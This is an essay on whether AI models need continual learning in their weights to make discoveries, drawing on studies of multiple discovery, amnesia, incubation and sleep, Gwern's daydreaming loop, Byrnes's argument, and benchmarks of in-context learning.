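Wiles worked in secret for most of seven years, but other people supplied many pieces of the proof. He used results by Flach and de Shalit and needed a theory that he had assigned his student Ravi Ramakrishna to develop. In May 1993 he found a missing step while reading a paper by Barry Mazur. Mazur had also helped Ribet, who recalls in NOVA's programme telling him over coffee that he was trying to extend an argument to prove a full conjecture. Mazur replied that Ribet had already done it and only needed to add one more piece of structure, which had never occurred to Ribet.

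Conversations like that one usually leave no record. In the early 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings at four leading molecular biology laboratories. More than half of the findings discussed were unexpected, and new explanations often came from several people, with one supplying a fact and another drawing the conclusion. In one case, two laboratories both had trouble with proteins sticking to a filter. The group whose members had varied backgrounds solved the problem in a single meeting, while a group of specialists in one bacterium spent weeks testing fixes. Dunbar also found that scientists tended to forget the analogies that had helped them. If so, memoir writers probably give their own long effort too much credit.

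Dunbar studied everyday research, where breakthroughs are rare, so we can't tell from his recordings how often major discoveries come out of meetings. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including major ones such as calculus and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a field has the necessary knowledge, someone is bound to take the next step. On this view, knowledge accumulates mostly in what everyone in the field can read.

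Derek de Solla Price pointed out in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance would produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. On average, about 184 apples will have two hands on them, 61 will have three and 15 will have four, which is very close to Merton's numbers. But about 368 will have none. So even if many discoveries are ready to be made, any particular one may not be made for a long time.

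Counting these cases takes some judgment, since two discoveries may be less alike, or less independent, than they appear in a list. David Fabricius, a pastor who exchanged letters with Kepler about Mars, arrived at nearly the same ellipse by combining circular motions. But he had known about Kepler's work for years, so it would be misleading to call his ellipse an independent discovery.

A model that has read the literature starts with much of the knowledge that made a discovery ripe, and it knows many fields at once. Consistent with this, Tao told Patel in March 2026 that almost all of the fifty or so Erdős problems people had solved with AI had received hardly any earlier work, and that a typical solution combined an obscure technique with a published result. These problems look like Price's untouched apples. A model cannot read what researchers share only in conversation, as de Shalit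 did with Wiles, and it will find few published accounts of failed attempts as frank as the one Wiles gave. But more years on the problem are only one way to fill these gaps in its reading.

### Forgotten struggles and quick successes

People remember Kepler, Darwin and Wiles because their long efforts succeeded. In NOVA's *Solving Fermat*, Wiles says that anyone working on the theorem could spend years getting nowhere, and that even on the right track, he might have needed methods that nobody would invent for another hundred years. Many others did spend years on Fermat, and few of them are remembered. Quick discoveries are also overlooked, because a problem solved within a week of being posed rarely becomes famous. The Conway knot drew attention largely because the problem had been open for so long.

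To find out whether long effort is necessary, we would need to know how often people succeed after weeks and after years on comparable problems. From biographies we learn only how long the successful ones took. If a final solution reuses earlier work, we know that work contributed, but not whether someone could have reached the result without years of effort. Wiles told NOVA that his breakthroughs "couldn't exist without" the months of stumbling before them, but he could not observe what would have happened otherwise.

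The same selection affects reports about AI. Tao told Patel that the published successes on Erdős problems looked amazing, but that systematic trials found a success rate of perhaps 1% or 2% on any given problem. His figures are for the models of early 2026, and later ones have done much better. Still, a fair comparison with people would include all the mathematicians who tried those problems and gave up.

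### What amnesia can and cannot tell us

In *LLM Daydreaming*, Gwern points to the lack of known discoverers with amnesia. This is weak evidence about what people can discover without accumulating anything, and experiments on amnesia and creative thinking are more informative.

*Cognitive Neuroscience Methodologies Provide Insight into Medial Temporal Lobe Contributions to Perception* (Rubin, 2013) reports a study that Rubin carried out with Melissa Duff and other colleagues. Five people with severe amnesia and ten healthy people of similar age and education took a standard test of creative thinking. The patients' amnesia came from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for forming new memories of facts and events. The tasks included listing uses for a cardboard box and turning an oval into an interesting picture. The patients averaged 57 on the verbal part and 75 on the drawing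 part, while the healthy people averaged 102 on both. One patient thought of two uses for the box, recycling it and making a fort, while the healthy person matched with that patient thought of 26, including a suit of armour.

The instructions and materials stayed in view, and no task lasted more than ten minutes, so the patients had little to remember. Rubin therefore suggests that the hippocampus also helps people to combine what they already know in new ways. Rubin, Watson and colleagues (2014), in *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior*, describe a taxi driver with hippocampal damage who could still find his way along some routes but had trouble when they left the main roads, although he had learned the city before his injury. Warren, Kurczek and Duff (2016), in *What relates newspaper, definite, and clothing?*, report deficits on puzzles with a single right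 answer too. (The word that goes with all three is "article".)

The experiment on creative thinking tested only five patients, two of whom had damage beyond the hippocampus. Three of the five also did badly at listing words that begin with a given letter, so they may have had a more general difficulty in producing answers. That is probably not the whole explanation, since one of those three scored highest among the patients on both parts of the creativity test.

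If Rubin's interpretation is right, people with this kind of amnesia are at a disadvantage even in a single afternoon's work, because they have trouble combining ideas in front of them. A model that starts with an empty context has lost its earlier findings, but it can still combine what it learned in training with the text it is reading. The lack of discoverers with this kind of amnesia may therefore have little to do with the lasting memory that models are missing.

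The comparison also fails for skills, because people with amnesia can often learn new ones. The best-known patient, H.M., learned skills normally after an operation that left him with almost no memory of new events. A model with fixed weights and good notes is in nearly the opposite position, since it can look up what happened in earlier sessions but has not become more skilful through the work. Some people with Huntington's disease are more like such a model, because they struggle to learn new skills but still recognise things they have recently seen. The disease also affects movement and planning, however, so we could learn little about models from their record of discoveries either.

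## Experiments on incubation and insight

The argument's second premise is that time away from a problem adds something that continuous work does not. Many people believe this because of stories like the one the mathematician Henri Poincaré told in 1908 about his work nearly thirty years earlier. He had struggled for two weeks with a new class of functions and had shown that some of them existed. Then he joined a geological excursion and, by his own account, forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he saw that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain immediately and checked the result when he got home.

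Poincaré wondered whether the trip had simply refreshed him, but thought it more likely that his mind had kept working without his knowledge. In *The Art of Thought* (1926), Graham Wallas drew on this and similar accounts to divide creative work into four stages: preparation, when a person works hard on the problem; incubation, when they leave it alone; illumination, when the idea arrives; and verification, when they check it. Psychologists still use "incubation" to mean a break from an unsolved problem after which it becomes easier to solve.

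We can't know from Poincaré's story what he would have found if he had stayed at his desk. People also have little reason to write about trips on which they had no new ideas.

### Comparing a break with more work

*Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* describes the standard experiment. One group works on a problem, rests or does an unrelated task, then returns to the problem, while a control group works straight through. Both groups should spend the same amount of time working on the problem, because otherwise an apparent benefit of the break could come from extra practice.

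*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes an early incubation experiment by the psychologist Jeanette Silveira. People had to join four chains of three links each into a necklace for at most 15 cents, when opening a link cost 2 cents and closing one cost 3 cents. The obvious method, joining the chains end to end, uses four links and costs 20 cents. Taking one chain apart and using its three links to join the others costs 15 cents. Silveira interrupted people thirteen minutes after they got stuck. Some returned to the problem after a short questionnaire, and others after a four-hour break. Textbooks usually quote solution rates of about 55% without a break and 85% with the four-hour break.

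Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, pooled 117 studies and found that taking a break improved performance by an average of 0.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who took a break would do better than about 63% of those who didn't. The improvement was 0.65 standard deviations for tasks with many possible answers, such as listing uses for a brick. Breaks helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less when a demanding task filled the break. The true average may be somewhat lower, since experiments that find no benefit are harder to publish.

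### Sleep and a hidden rule

Several of the best-known experiments use a number puzzle with a hidden shortcut. People see eight digits, each a 1, 4 or 9, and compare the first two. If they match, the answer is that digit, and if they differ, the answer is the third possible digit. People then compare that answer with the next digit, and so on to the end. For 1 1 4 4 9 4 9 4, the answers are 1, 9, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 9, and only the final 9 counts. Nobody tells them that the last three answers always repeat the previous three in reverse order. The second answer is therefore the same as the final one, and anyone who notices the pattern can stop there.

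In 2004 Ullrich Wagner and colleagues trained 66 people on this puzzle and brought them back eight hours later. Of the 22 who had slept, 13 found the shortcut. Only 5 of the 22 who had stayed awake overnight found it, and only 5 of the 22 who had stayed awake during the day. Another 40 people did all their work in one sitting, 20 in the morning after a night's sleep and 20 in the evening. Five people in each of these groups found the shortcut.

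Eight waking hours away from the puzzle made no apparent difference, since 23% of people who took that break found the rule, compared with 25% of people who had no break. Sleep helped only people who had already worked on the puzzle. This supports a narrower claim than the second premise, and later results have been mixed. In *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018) mention a repeat of the experiment in which sleep helped young adults but not older ones. They add that Wagner's own group did not see such a high success rate again.

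Lacaux, Andrillon and colleagues (2021), in *Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot*, gave the number puzzle to 103 people, with a 20-minute break in a reclining chair. Each person held a bottle that would fall and wake them if they dozed off. Sixteen people had found the rule before the break. Among the rest, 20 of the 24 who reached only the lightest stage of sleep found it afterwards, compared with 15 of the 49 who stayed awake and 2 of the 14 who slept more deeply. The light sleepers had been asleep for only about a minute. People who found the rule after the break worked through 94 more strings on average before they noticed it, so they didn't wake up with the answer.

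Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, tried to confirm this with a different task and registered their prediction in advance. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and partway through, the colour of the dots began to indicate the correct answer. After a 20-minute break, 24 of 28 people who had reached deeper sleep (N2) noticed the colour rule, compared with 14 of 22 light sleepers and 10 of 18 who had stayed awake. This reversed the earlier pattern, in which people who reached deeper sleep did worst.

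The difference between the tasks may explain the reversal. But neither team could assign people to a stage of sleep, so whatever lets someone doze off in a laboratory may also affect their chance of spotting a rule. Löwe and colleagues have somewhat better evidence about the effect of the break as a whole. Overall, 71% of their participants found the rule, compared with 49% in their earlier study of nearly the same task without a break.

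Schönauer and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to four groups and gave them ten magic tricks to work out and three classic puzzles that require people to give up a false assumption. One puzzle is to connect a square grid of nine dots with four straight lines, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the grid. Everyone made two attempts. Two groups had a three-hour break between attempts, which one group spent asleep and the other awake. The other two groups spent three hours asleep or awake first, then made both attempts back to back. All four groups worked out about 1.4 more tricks on the second attempt, and neither the break nor sleep helped with the puzzles.

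The experiment was too small to settle the matter. Schönauer and colleagues say they had an 80% chance of detecting an effect that explained 10% of the variation in people's scores. A benefit of the average size in Sio and Ormerod's analysis would explain only about 2.5%, so Schönauer's team could easily have missed it. They also gave people only a minute for their first attempt at each classic puzzle, perhaps too little time to get properly stuck.

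### Dreams and wandering thoughts

*Targeted Memory Reactivation During Sleep Improves Next-Day Problem Solving* (Sanders et al., 2019) describes an attempt to influence what the sleeping brain works on. In the evening, 57 people tried to solve puzzles, each paired with a sound. During the night, a device quietly played the sounds for half of the puzzles each person had failed to solve. The next day, people solved 32% of those puzzles and 21% of the other unsolved ones. Each person attempted both kinds after the same night's sleep, so general rest can't explain the gap.

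Konkoly, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Creative problem-solving after experimentally provoking dreams of unsolved puzzles during REM sleep*, tried something similar during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. Most of their 20 volunteers often had lucid dreams, in which people know they are dreaming. The volunteers solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamt about and 17% of the rest, but they may have dreamt about the puzzles they were already closest to solving. The researchers chose at random which puzzles' sounds to play. Volunteers solved 30% of the puzzles with sounds and 22% of those without, which was not a reliable difference overall. They solved only one of the nine puzzles they dreamt about in lucid dreams.

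A third experiment measured changes in how people connect ideas. In *REM sleep favors the restructuring of problem-related semantic associations*, Bieth, Decat and colleagues (2026) asked 111 people how Zoe could throw a stone that lands in the sky. (She is playing hopscotch, and French children call the last part of the diagram the sky.) After a 90-minute break, 5 of 44 people who had reached REM sleep solved the riddle, compared with 1 of 20 who had only other kinds of sleep and 4 of 20 who had spent the time on a jigsaw. Before and after the break, people also rated how closely pairs of relevant words were related. Distantly related words tended to seem closer after REM sleep than after time awake. Such a change might help someone find an unusual solution, but it did not noticeably help here. With only ten solvers in total, the experiment could have missed a fairly large benefit.

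In *Inspired by Distraction*, Baird, Smallwood and colleagues (2012) asked 145 people for unusual uses of everyday objects, then gave most of them a 12-minute break. One group spent the break on an easy task that let their minds wander, another did a harder task that kept their attention on recent digits, and a third sat quietly. A fourth group had no break. When all four groups returned to the same objects, the easy-task group improved more than the other three, which did not differ reliably from each other. That group had no such advantage with new objects.

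This result may not be reliable. FORRT's *Inspired by Distraction*, an entry in a public list of replications, records one attempt to repeat it, by Murray and colleagues in 2024. Their two studies, with 443 people, found no evidence that mind-wandering during a break improved this kind of creativity. However, *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance* (McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan, 2025) found that people whose minds wandered more improved more on a writing task, though the wandering may not have caused the improvement.

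### Why a break might help

A break may help simply because people work better when they are rested, though Poincaré thought this less likely than unconscious work. But rest should help with any problem, and in Baird's experiment the easy task helped only with objects people had already seen. In Wagner's experiment, sleep made people more likely to find the rule only if they had practised beforehand. If those results are right, a break sometimes helps with a particular problem in a way that rest alone doesn't explain.

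Another explanation is that a break weakens fixation, in which a wrong approach keeps coming to mind and gets in the way. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, describes an experiment in which people received misleading hints for word puzzles. After a break, those who had forgotten the hints were more likely to solve the puzzles, and longer breaks made forgetting more likely. If forgetting is what helps, a month-long break might help more than a short one. On a related view, people need only turn their attention elsewhere for a while, so a short break should work as well as a long one.

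During a break, people may also come across an object or remark that gives them a useful cue. Psychologists can test whether such cues help by planting them. Schönauer and colleagues describe an experiment with puzzles that ask for a word linking three others, such as "bowl" for dust, cereal and fish. A nap with REM sleep helped people find the word only if they had seen it earlier in a different task. Cues can therefore help, but the experiment didn't measure how often people come across useful ones in ordinary life.

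Ideas can also become easier to recall because related ideas are active in memory, which psychologists call spreading activation. The words in an unsolved puzzle might stay slightly active, and the activation might eventually spread to the missing word. If so, breaks should help more with word links than with puzzles like the nine dots, where people have to abandon an assumption. Schönauer and colleagues interpret the sleep research in roughly this way, although one of the experiments on word links found no benefit either.

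Poincaré's explanation, unconscious work, is the hardest to test. Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period*, describe it as the main rival to theories in which only conscious thought solves problems. One argument for it is that light tasks during a break seem to help more than demanding ones. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious* interprets this as a sign that the unconscious needs spare mental capacity to analyse the problem. But spare capacity would also help someone who secretly thought about the problem, or whose mind wandered to a useful cue. Baird and colleagues asked participants whether they had deliberately thought about the problem and found no difference between the groups, though people may not remember such thoughts well.

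People mostly don't come back from a break with the answer, though they should if the unconscious had finished the work. Silveira asked people to think aloud, and after the break they usually carried on much as before. The people in Lacaux's experiment needed dozens more strings after the break before they found the answer. The best evidence for some kind of processing during a break is Sanders's experiment, in which sounds affected some puzzles and not others. But the sounds may only have strengthened people's memory of those puzzles, which would make them easier to work on the next day.

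### From one night to several years

All of these breaks lasted between ten minutes and one night. The problems took minutes to solve, needed no specialist knowledge and usually depended on a single trick. The results don't show that the benefit keeps growing over months, or that it applies to problems like the ones Kepler and Wiles worked on. Wiles returned successfully to a method he had dropped three years earlier, but by then he had learned two of the pieces he needed. Over such a long time, the effect of being away is nearly impossible to separate from the effect of learning something new.

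Most experiments give both groups equal working time. This makes sense for people, who have to sleep anyway, but a model could spend those hours working. *Exposure to Ideas* describes one experiment that comes closer to comparing a break with continued work. Everyone had 36 minutes to write down ideas, and some people rested for six of those minutes. In the last ten minutes, the people who had rested produced more ideas than those who had worked throughout. But this result leaves out the earlier part of the session, when the group without breaks had more time to write.

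A model might get some of the same benefits without waiting:

| What a break may do for a person | Nearest equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Relieve tiredness | A shorter context, since accuracy can fall as the window fills |
| Let a wrong approach fade | A fresh session without the failed attempt |
| Bring a chance cue | A search that adds papers or old notes to the context |
| Keep related ideas active | Text that stays in the context window |
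| Allow unconscious work | None, because nothing runs between sessions |

A model could work on the problem overnight in a scheduled session, but this would be the same ordinary reasoning it does at any other time. Löwe and colleagues speculate that sleep weakens connections throughout the brain and leaves a "cleaner slate", which for a model would mean changing its weights.

### Getting stuck on earlier work

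People can become fixated on a method within minutes. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice. After several problems of this type, they had to get 20 units from jars of 23, 49 and 3. Most used the long method again, although 23 minus 3 gives 20. People who hadn't practised the long method usually saw the short one.

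Expertise can have the same effect. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position with a familiar checkmate and a quicker, less familiar one. Players who had seen the familiar checkmate said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares it used. The years of preparation that help an expert recognise a position can also make a wrong idea harder to dismiss.

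A language model can get stuck for a more mechanical reason. It computes each new token from everything in its context window, so a long failed argument can make more of the same argument more likely. Muru Zhang and colleagues studied a small version of this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) by asking models questions such as whether a certain number is prime. GPT-4 and an earlier ChatGPT model tended to answer yes or no immediately, and when the answer was wrong, they often justified it with a false claim, such as a factor that does not divide the number. Shown these claims in a separate session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own as wrong, and the earlier model 67%. The models knew enough to reject most of the claims once the original wrong answer was no longer in their context.

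Philippe Laban and colleagues found something similar in longer exchanges in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They gave fifteen models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces over several messages, and performance was 39% lower on average with the pieces. When they put all the pieces into the first message of a new conversation, the models did about 95% as well as with the original instructions. With two of the models, they also tried repeating all the pieces at the end of the old conversation, but this recovered only part of the loss. The information was the same both times, so the models' own earlier attempts, which were still in the context window, probably caused the difference.

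These are old models by the standards of late 2026, and the tasks were short. Current models reason for much longer and often correct themselves. But the reasoning models of early 2025 did no better in Laban's conversations, so longer reasoning did not automatically fix the problem. If the problem persists in long mathematical work, forgetting will sometimes be an advantage.

Starting a fresh session also discards correct work. In the lemma example, the model would lose the reduction to bipartite graphs along with the failed sampling argument. Giving the new session a short list of established results would preserve the reduction and leave out the pages that might pull the model back towards sampling. Restarting can't remove a fixation that comes from the weights, so the same model will probably try induction early in the next session too, much as the chess players kept seeing the familiar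 checkmate. Running many sessions may help if a few of them begin differently.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The incubation experiments are about returning to a known problem. Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* is more concerned with thoughts that arrive unasked. Gwern suspects that the brain produces them by constantly combining memories in the background and bringing only the interesting results to our attention. The essay presents this as a guess about the brain, but turns it into a procedure that a programmer could run:

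1. Pick two concepts at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. Ask a model for a connection between them that is not obvious, such as an analogy, a hypothesis or a research question.
3. Ask a model acting as a critic to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the result to the store if it scores well, so that later rounds can combine it with something else.

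A store of *N* concepts contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10,000 concepts give 49,995,000 pairs. If exploring and judging each pair takes 1,000 tokens, going through all of them once takes about 50 billion tokens. At one pair a second, one copy of the model would need about nineteen months, and a thousand copies would need about fourteen hours.

Some discoveries combine more than two concepts, and the same store contains about 167 billion sets of three. Gwern argues that the loop can mostly ignore these sets. If two of the three concepts make an interesting pair, the loop will store that result and can add the third later. It would miss combinations in which no pair looks interesting. Each stored result also creates about 10,000 new pairs, so the loop need not run out of pairs.

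Gwern's twentyfold cost estimate is a rough upper limit based on people, not on a count of pairs. Cheap electricity and off-peak computing would save only a little. Limiting the search to topics close to the user's interests would save much more, but Gwern worries that the most distant pairs may be the valuable ones.

The critic is probably a bigger problem than the number of pairs. Suppose one pair in a million leads to something valuable, so the whole store has about 50 such pairs. If the critic wrongly approves 1% of the others, it will add 500,000 worthless ideas along with the good ones, and later rounds will combine those too. Gwern assumes that good ideas are easier to recognise than to produce, but warns that such a search can exploit the critic's mistakes, and raises the possibility of outside review before anything enters the store.

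The essay does not test the loop, but Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto tested two similar steps in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics in language processing, and all but about 200 per topic were near-duplicates. Expert reviewers rated the model's best ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. But the best automatic judge agreed with the experts on which ideas were better only 53% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The experts agreed with each other only 56% of the time, so the task is hard for people too.

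In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues had 43 researchers carry out the model's ideas and human ideas. Once reviewers could see the results, ratings fell more for the model's ideas than for the human ones. Pairing concepts at random might reduce duplicate ideas, but it would not improve the model's judgment of them. Better models may judge ideas better, and in mathematics the proof checker Lean can at least reject false proofs.

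A mathematician who is stuck could also run a much smaller version of the loop, pairing the unsolved problem with each concept in the store. A store of 10,000 concepts would then give only 10,000 pairs, or about 10 million tokens at the same rate. The search would supply the chance cues that a person might meet on a walk, and the critic's job would be clearer because it could check whether each cue suggests a new step in the proof.

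## Whether new concepts must be learned in the weights

Gwern's loop combines concepts already in its store, but a breakthrough might need a concept that appears nowhere in the model's training data. The argument's fourth premise is that a model can't work with such a concept when it is available only as text in the context window, because that text does not replace learning in the weights. Steven Byrnes has defended this premise in detail.

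### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes thinks people who discuss continual learning worry too much about models losing information. He distinguishes information, such as a list of failed approaches, which fits in a file, from knowledge, a new way of thinking about a subject that later knowledge builds on. His examples of building such knowledge are AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and a person who has spent twenty years in a new career. He argues that no set of notes could replace the twenty years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert, and that no context window could turn GPT-2, a model from 2019, into GPT-5.

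His reasoning has four steps:

1. People and programs like AlphaZero gain knowledge by changing the connections in their brains or networks, over a very large number of small steps.
2. A language model's weights stay fixed during use, so only its activations change. (Activations are the temporary numbers that a network computes from the text in front of it.)
3. To match such a learner, the model would have to imitate in its activations everything that the learner does by changing its weights.
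4. Activations can imitate a few steps of this kind of learning, but not millions.

Byrnes concludes that a longer context window cannot replace years of learning. He imagines a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error over a million rounds, while a second network watches and learns to predict its moves. Once the second network's weights are frozen, it would have to run the program's whole learning procedure inside its activations to keep improving as the program did. Byrnes doubts that any real network could do this, even with thousands of tokens of written reasoning.

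Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes asks what would happen if someone sealed a country of real geniuses in a datacentre for a hundred years, with a virtual world to live in. He expects that they would come out with entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, and that models with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows. He thinks future models might do as well as the geniuses if they all had one minute instead of a century.

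In the other thought experiment, someone fills a model's context window with a huge textbook on a whole field of science wildly different from anything in the training data. Byrnes asks whether the model could understand the field, criticise it and build on it, and answers "absolutely not". This is a prediction, since nobody has such a textbook. He also says his argument does not show that language models are stupid or that they could never lead to superintelligence.

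### Where the replies disagree with him

Some of Byrnes's readers think in-context learning is more powerful than he allows. One suggests that it approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with many hypotheses and shifts its confidence towards those that predict the data best. If so, activations might support a lot of learning, contrary to step 4. Byrnes answers that Bayesian inference can only choose among the hypotheses it starts with, and that for a really new field the right one lies far outside a model's range. Michael Laskin and colleagues reported some evidence against him in 2022. They trained a network on records of other programs learning by trial and error, and found that it then improved at new tasks with its weights fixed. Byrnes mentions this work but hesitates to take it at face value.

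Another reply is that step 3 is wrong, and a model need not imitate the whole process of learning. A student who reads about calculus does not repeat Newton's years of work, and Abel and Galois started from what Lagrange had written. A model might likewise read the results of long learning without repeating it, then write down what it adds for the next session. Byrnes's textbook directly challenges this, because he thinks the model would fail even with the finished product in front of it. Students do have an advantage over the model, since their brains change as they read and do the exercises.

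Another reader rejects the distinction between information and knowledge. This reader argues that a system that keeps recording new facts and using them is learning, and that its database might eventually hold the contents of a thousand textbooks that nobody has written yet. Byrnes doesn't mind if people call this continual learning, but says he means something else. The distinction is blurred in mathematics, where a file can contain a new definition and theorems about it. But a stored textbook helps only if the model can use what it reads, so this reply also depends on the textbook question.

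A fourth reply is that Byrnes's objection is really to how language models learn in the first place, not to their weights being fixed afterwards. If some learning process gave a network true understanding, an engineer could freeze its weights, and the frozen copy would understand just as much. Byrnes could answer that the frozen copy would be fine only until it needed another new concept.

### The same facts in context and in training

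Experiments can test premise 4 on a small scale by putting new material in a model's context window and, separately, fine-tuning the model on the same material, which means training it further on a small set of texts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They then asked questions that required the model to go slightly beyond what the texts stated.

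One set of texts described invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. The training texts gave the name before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. When the texts were in its context, the model chose the right name nearly every time. After fine-tuning on them, it did worse than guessing and was almost always wrong, because it chose names that the training had taught it to produce.

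The other tests used invented words and rules:

| New material | What the test required | Which worked better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reversing a comparison | Context, by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | Drawing the conclusion | Context, clearly |
| A hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names | Reversals and deductions | Context, moderately |
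| The same hierarchy | Facts about a category when the texts gave only its parent | Little difference, and hard both ways |
| Rules for "derivatoids", a made-up version of derivatives in calculus | New combinations of the rules | Context, when examples were few |

Under the derivatoid rules, for example, *b*^*x* becomes *x*^*b*, and sin becomes "meep". More examples steadily improved the fine-tuned model but made little difference to the model that saw them in context. A smaller version of Gemini also did better on some of the deductions after fine-tuning than with the texts in context.

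Combining in-context learning with fine-tuning often gave the best results. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training texts in context and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did as well as in-context learning on the celebrity test and better on several others. So training had often failed because the texts left their consequences unstated, and a model could work those out by reading the texts in context. According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the sharp boundary between context and weights is artificial, since connections in the brain adapt over periods from milliseconds to a lifetime.

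These results are the opposite of what premise 4 predicts, but they involve small amounts of new material. Learning that one invented animal is more dangerous than another, for example, does not change how anyone thinks about animals. The model also had some trouble with unfamiliar words and did worse on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense. The experiments used one family of models that predates the current generation of reasoning models.

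### Learning an unfamiliar system from text

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Byrnes's textbook. Experts wrote or adapted 500 documents containing material that models were unlikely to have seen in training, along with 1,899 tasks that depended on it. One document sets out the legal system of a fictional country, and others describe new programming languages or altered mathematical definitions. The experts spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks. A model tested without the documents solved less than 1% of the tasks.

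With the documents, ten leading models from 2025 solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems. They did better with laws and regulations laid out like a reference manual, where every model solved more than 29%. The hardest tasks required finding a pattern in data or working within a simulated environment, and models solved 11.8% of these. Longer reasoning raised GPT-5.1's overall score by only 2.5 points.

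These scores support Byrnes less strongly than they appear to, because an answer had to meet every one of a task's requirements, and tasks had 16.6 on average. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 25% of such tasks. Some requirements had little to do with learning, and about a third of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error. In more than half of its failures, the model had ignored something in the document.

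Most of what the models missed was in the text they were given. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that 95.5% of the requirements can be traced to the task or the document, and 71.6% are stated outright. Twelve existing methods for helping a model use its context added little to giving it the whole document. The best published result on the benchmark, according to *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), is 28.1%, also with GPT-5.1. To get that result, the model wrote out what a correct answer must satisfy, then checked and repaired its answer. A checklist would help little if the model could not understand the new material, so at least some of the failures were probably oversights.

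*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that is harder to attribute to carelessness. The researchers arranged sixteen unrelated words in a hidden four-by-four grid and gave models a long list of words produced by stepping at random between neighbouring squares. The models' internal activations for neighbouring words became more alike, until they roughly matched the layout of the grid. The researchers then gave the models examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and asked them to apply it to another word.

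Four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights got at most about 40% right on this grid. When the researchers instead stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%. The grid was therefore present in the activations, but the models could hardly use it. Lepori and colleagues call such representations "inert". Larger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models tested with stated coordinates got almost everything right.

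This suggests a more limited version of premise 4. In these tests, models could use a new structure when somebody had described it, but struggled when they had to work it out from raw data. Byrnes's textbook would contain descriptions, whereas models in his sealed datacentre would have to find the structures themselves. If a model did work out the grid and write down the coordinates, its next session could presumably use them.

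Newer models have made progress on a longer task. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model plays an obscure wilderness board game ten times, and only the last two games count. The model has the rules and can take notes, but its weights do not change. In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference to scores or lowered them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives after ten games than after two, in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more.

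OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to exploit a card that lets a player skip much of the game's strategy, as the best of the human players had. Epoch AI then banned the card, and leading models still scored above the median person on average. The models learned a complicated system through text, but its parts, such as cards, maps and tired hikers, were familiar, so Byrnes could say that it required no new way of thinking.

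### An invented algebra

A small example from algebra makes it easier to see what a success would prove. Take a finite set with an operation ∘ that combines any two elements into one. Call it a *tarn* (an invented name) if it obeys three rules:

- (*x*∘*y*)∘*y* = *x*.
- (*x*∘*y*)∘*z* = (*x*∘*z*)∘*y*.
- For any *a* and *b*, there is some *y* with *a*∘*y* = *b*.

You can think of each element *y* as a move that takes *x* to *x*∘*y*. Making the same move twice returns you to where you started, the order of moves doesn't matter, and you can get from any element to any other in one move.

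**Lemma 1.** A tarn has exactly as many different moves as elements. Let *a* be any element. Moves lead from *a* to every element, so there are at least as many moves as elements. There are no more, because two moves *y* and *z* that agree at *a* agree everywhere. Any *x* equals *a*∘*w* for some *w*, so *x*∘*y* = (*a*∘*y*)∘*w* = (*a*∘*z*)∘*w* = *x*∘*z*.

**Lemma 2.** Any two moves in a row have the same effect as some single move. The move that leads from *a* to where the two moves end agrees with them at *a*, so it agrees with them everywhere, for the same reason as before.

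**Problem.** Can a tarn have 12 elements?
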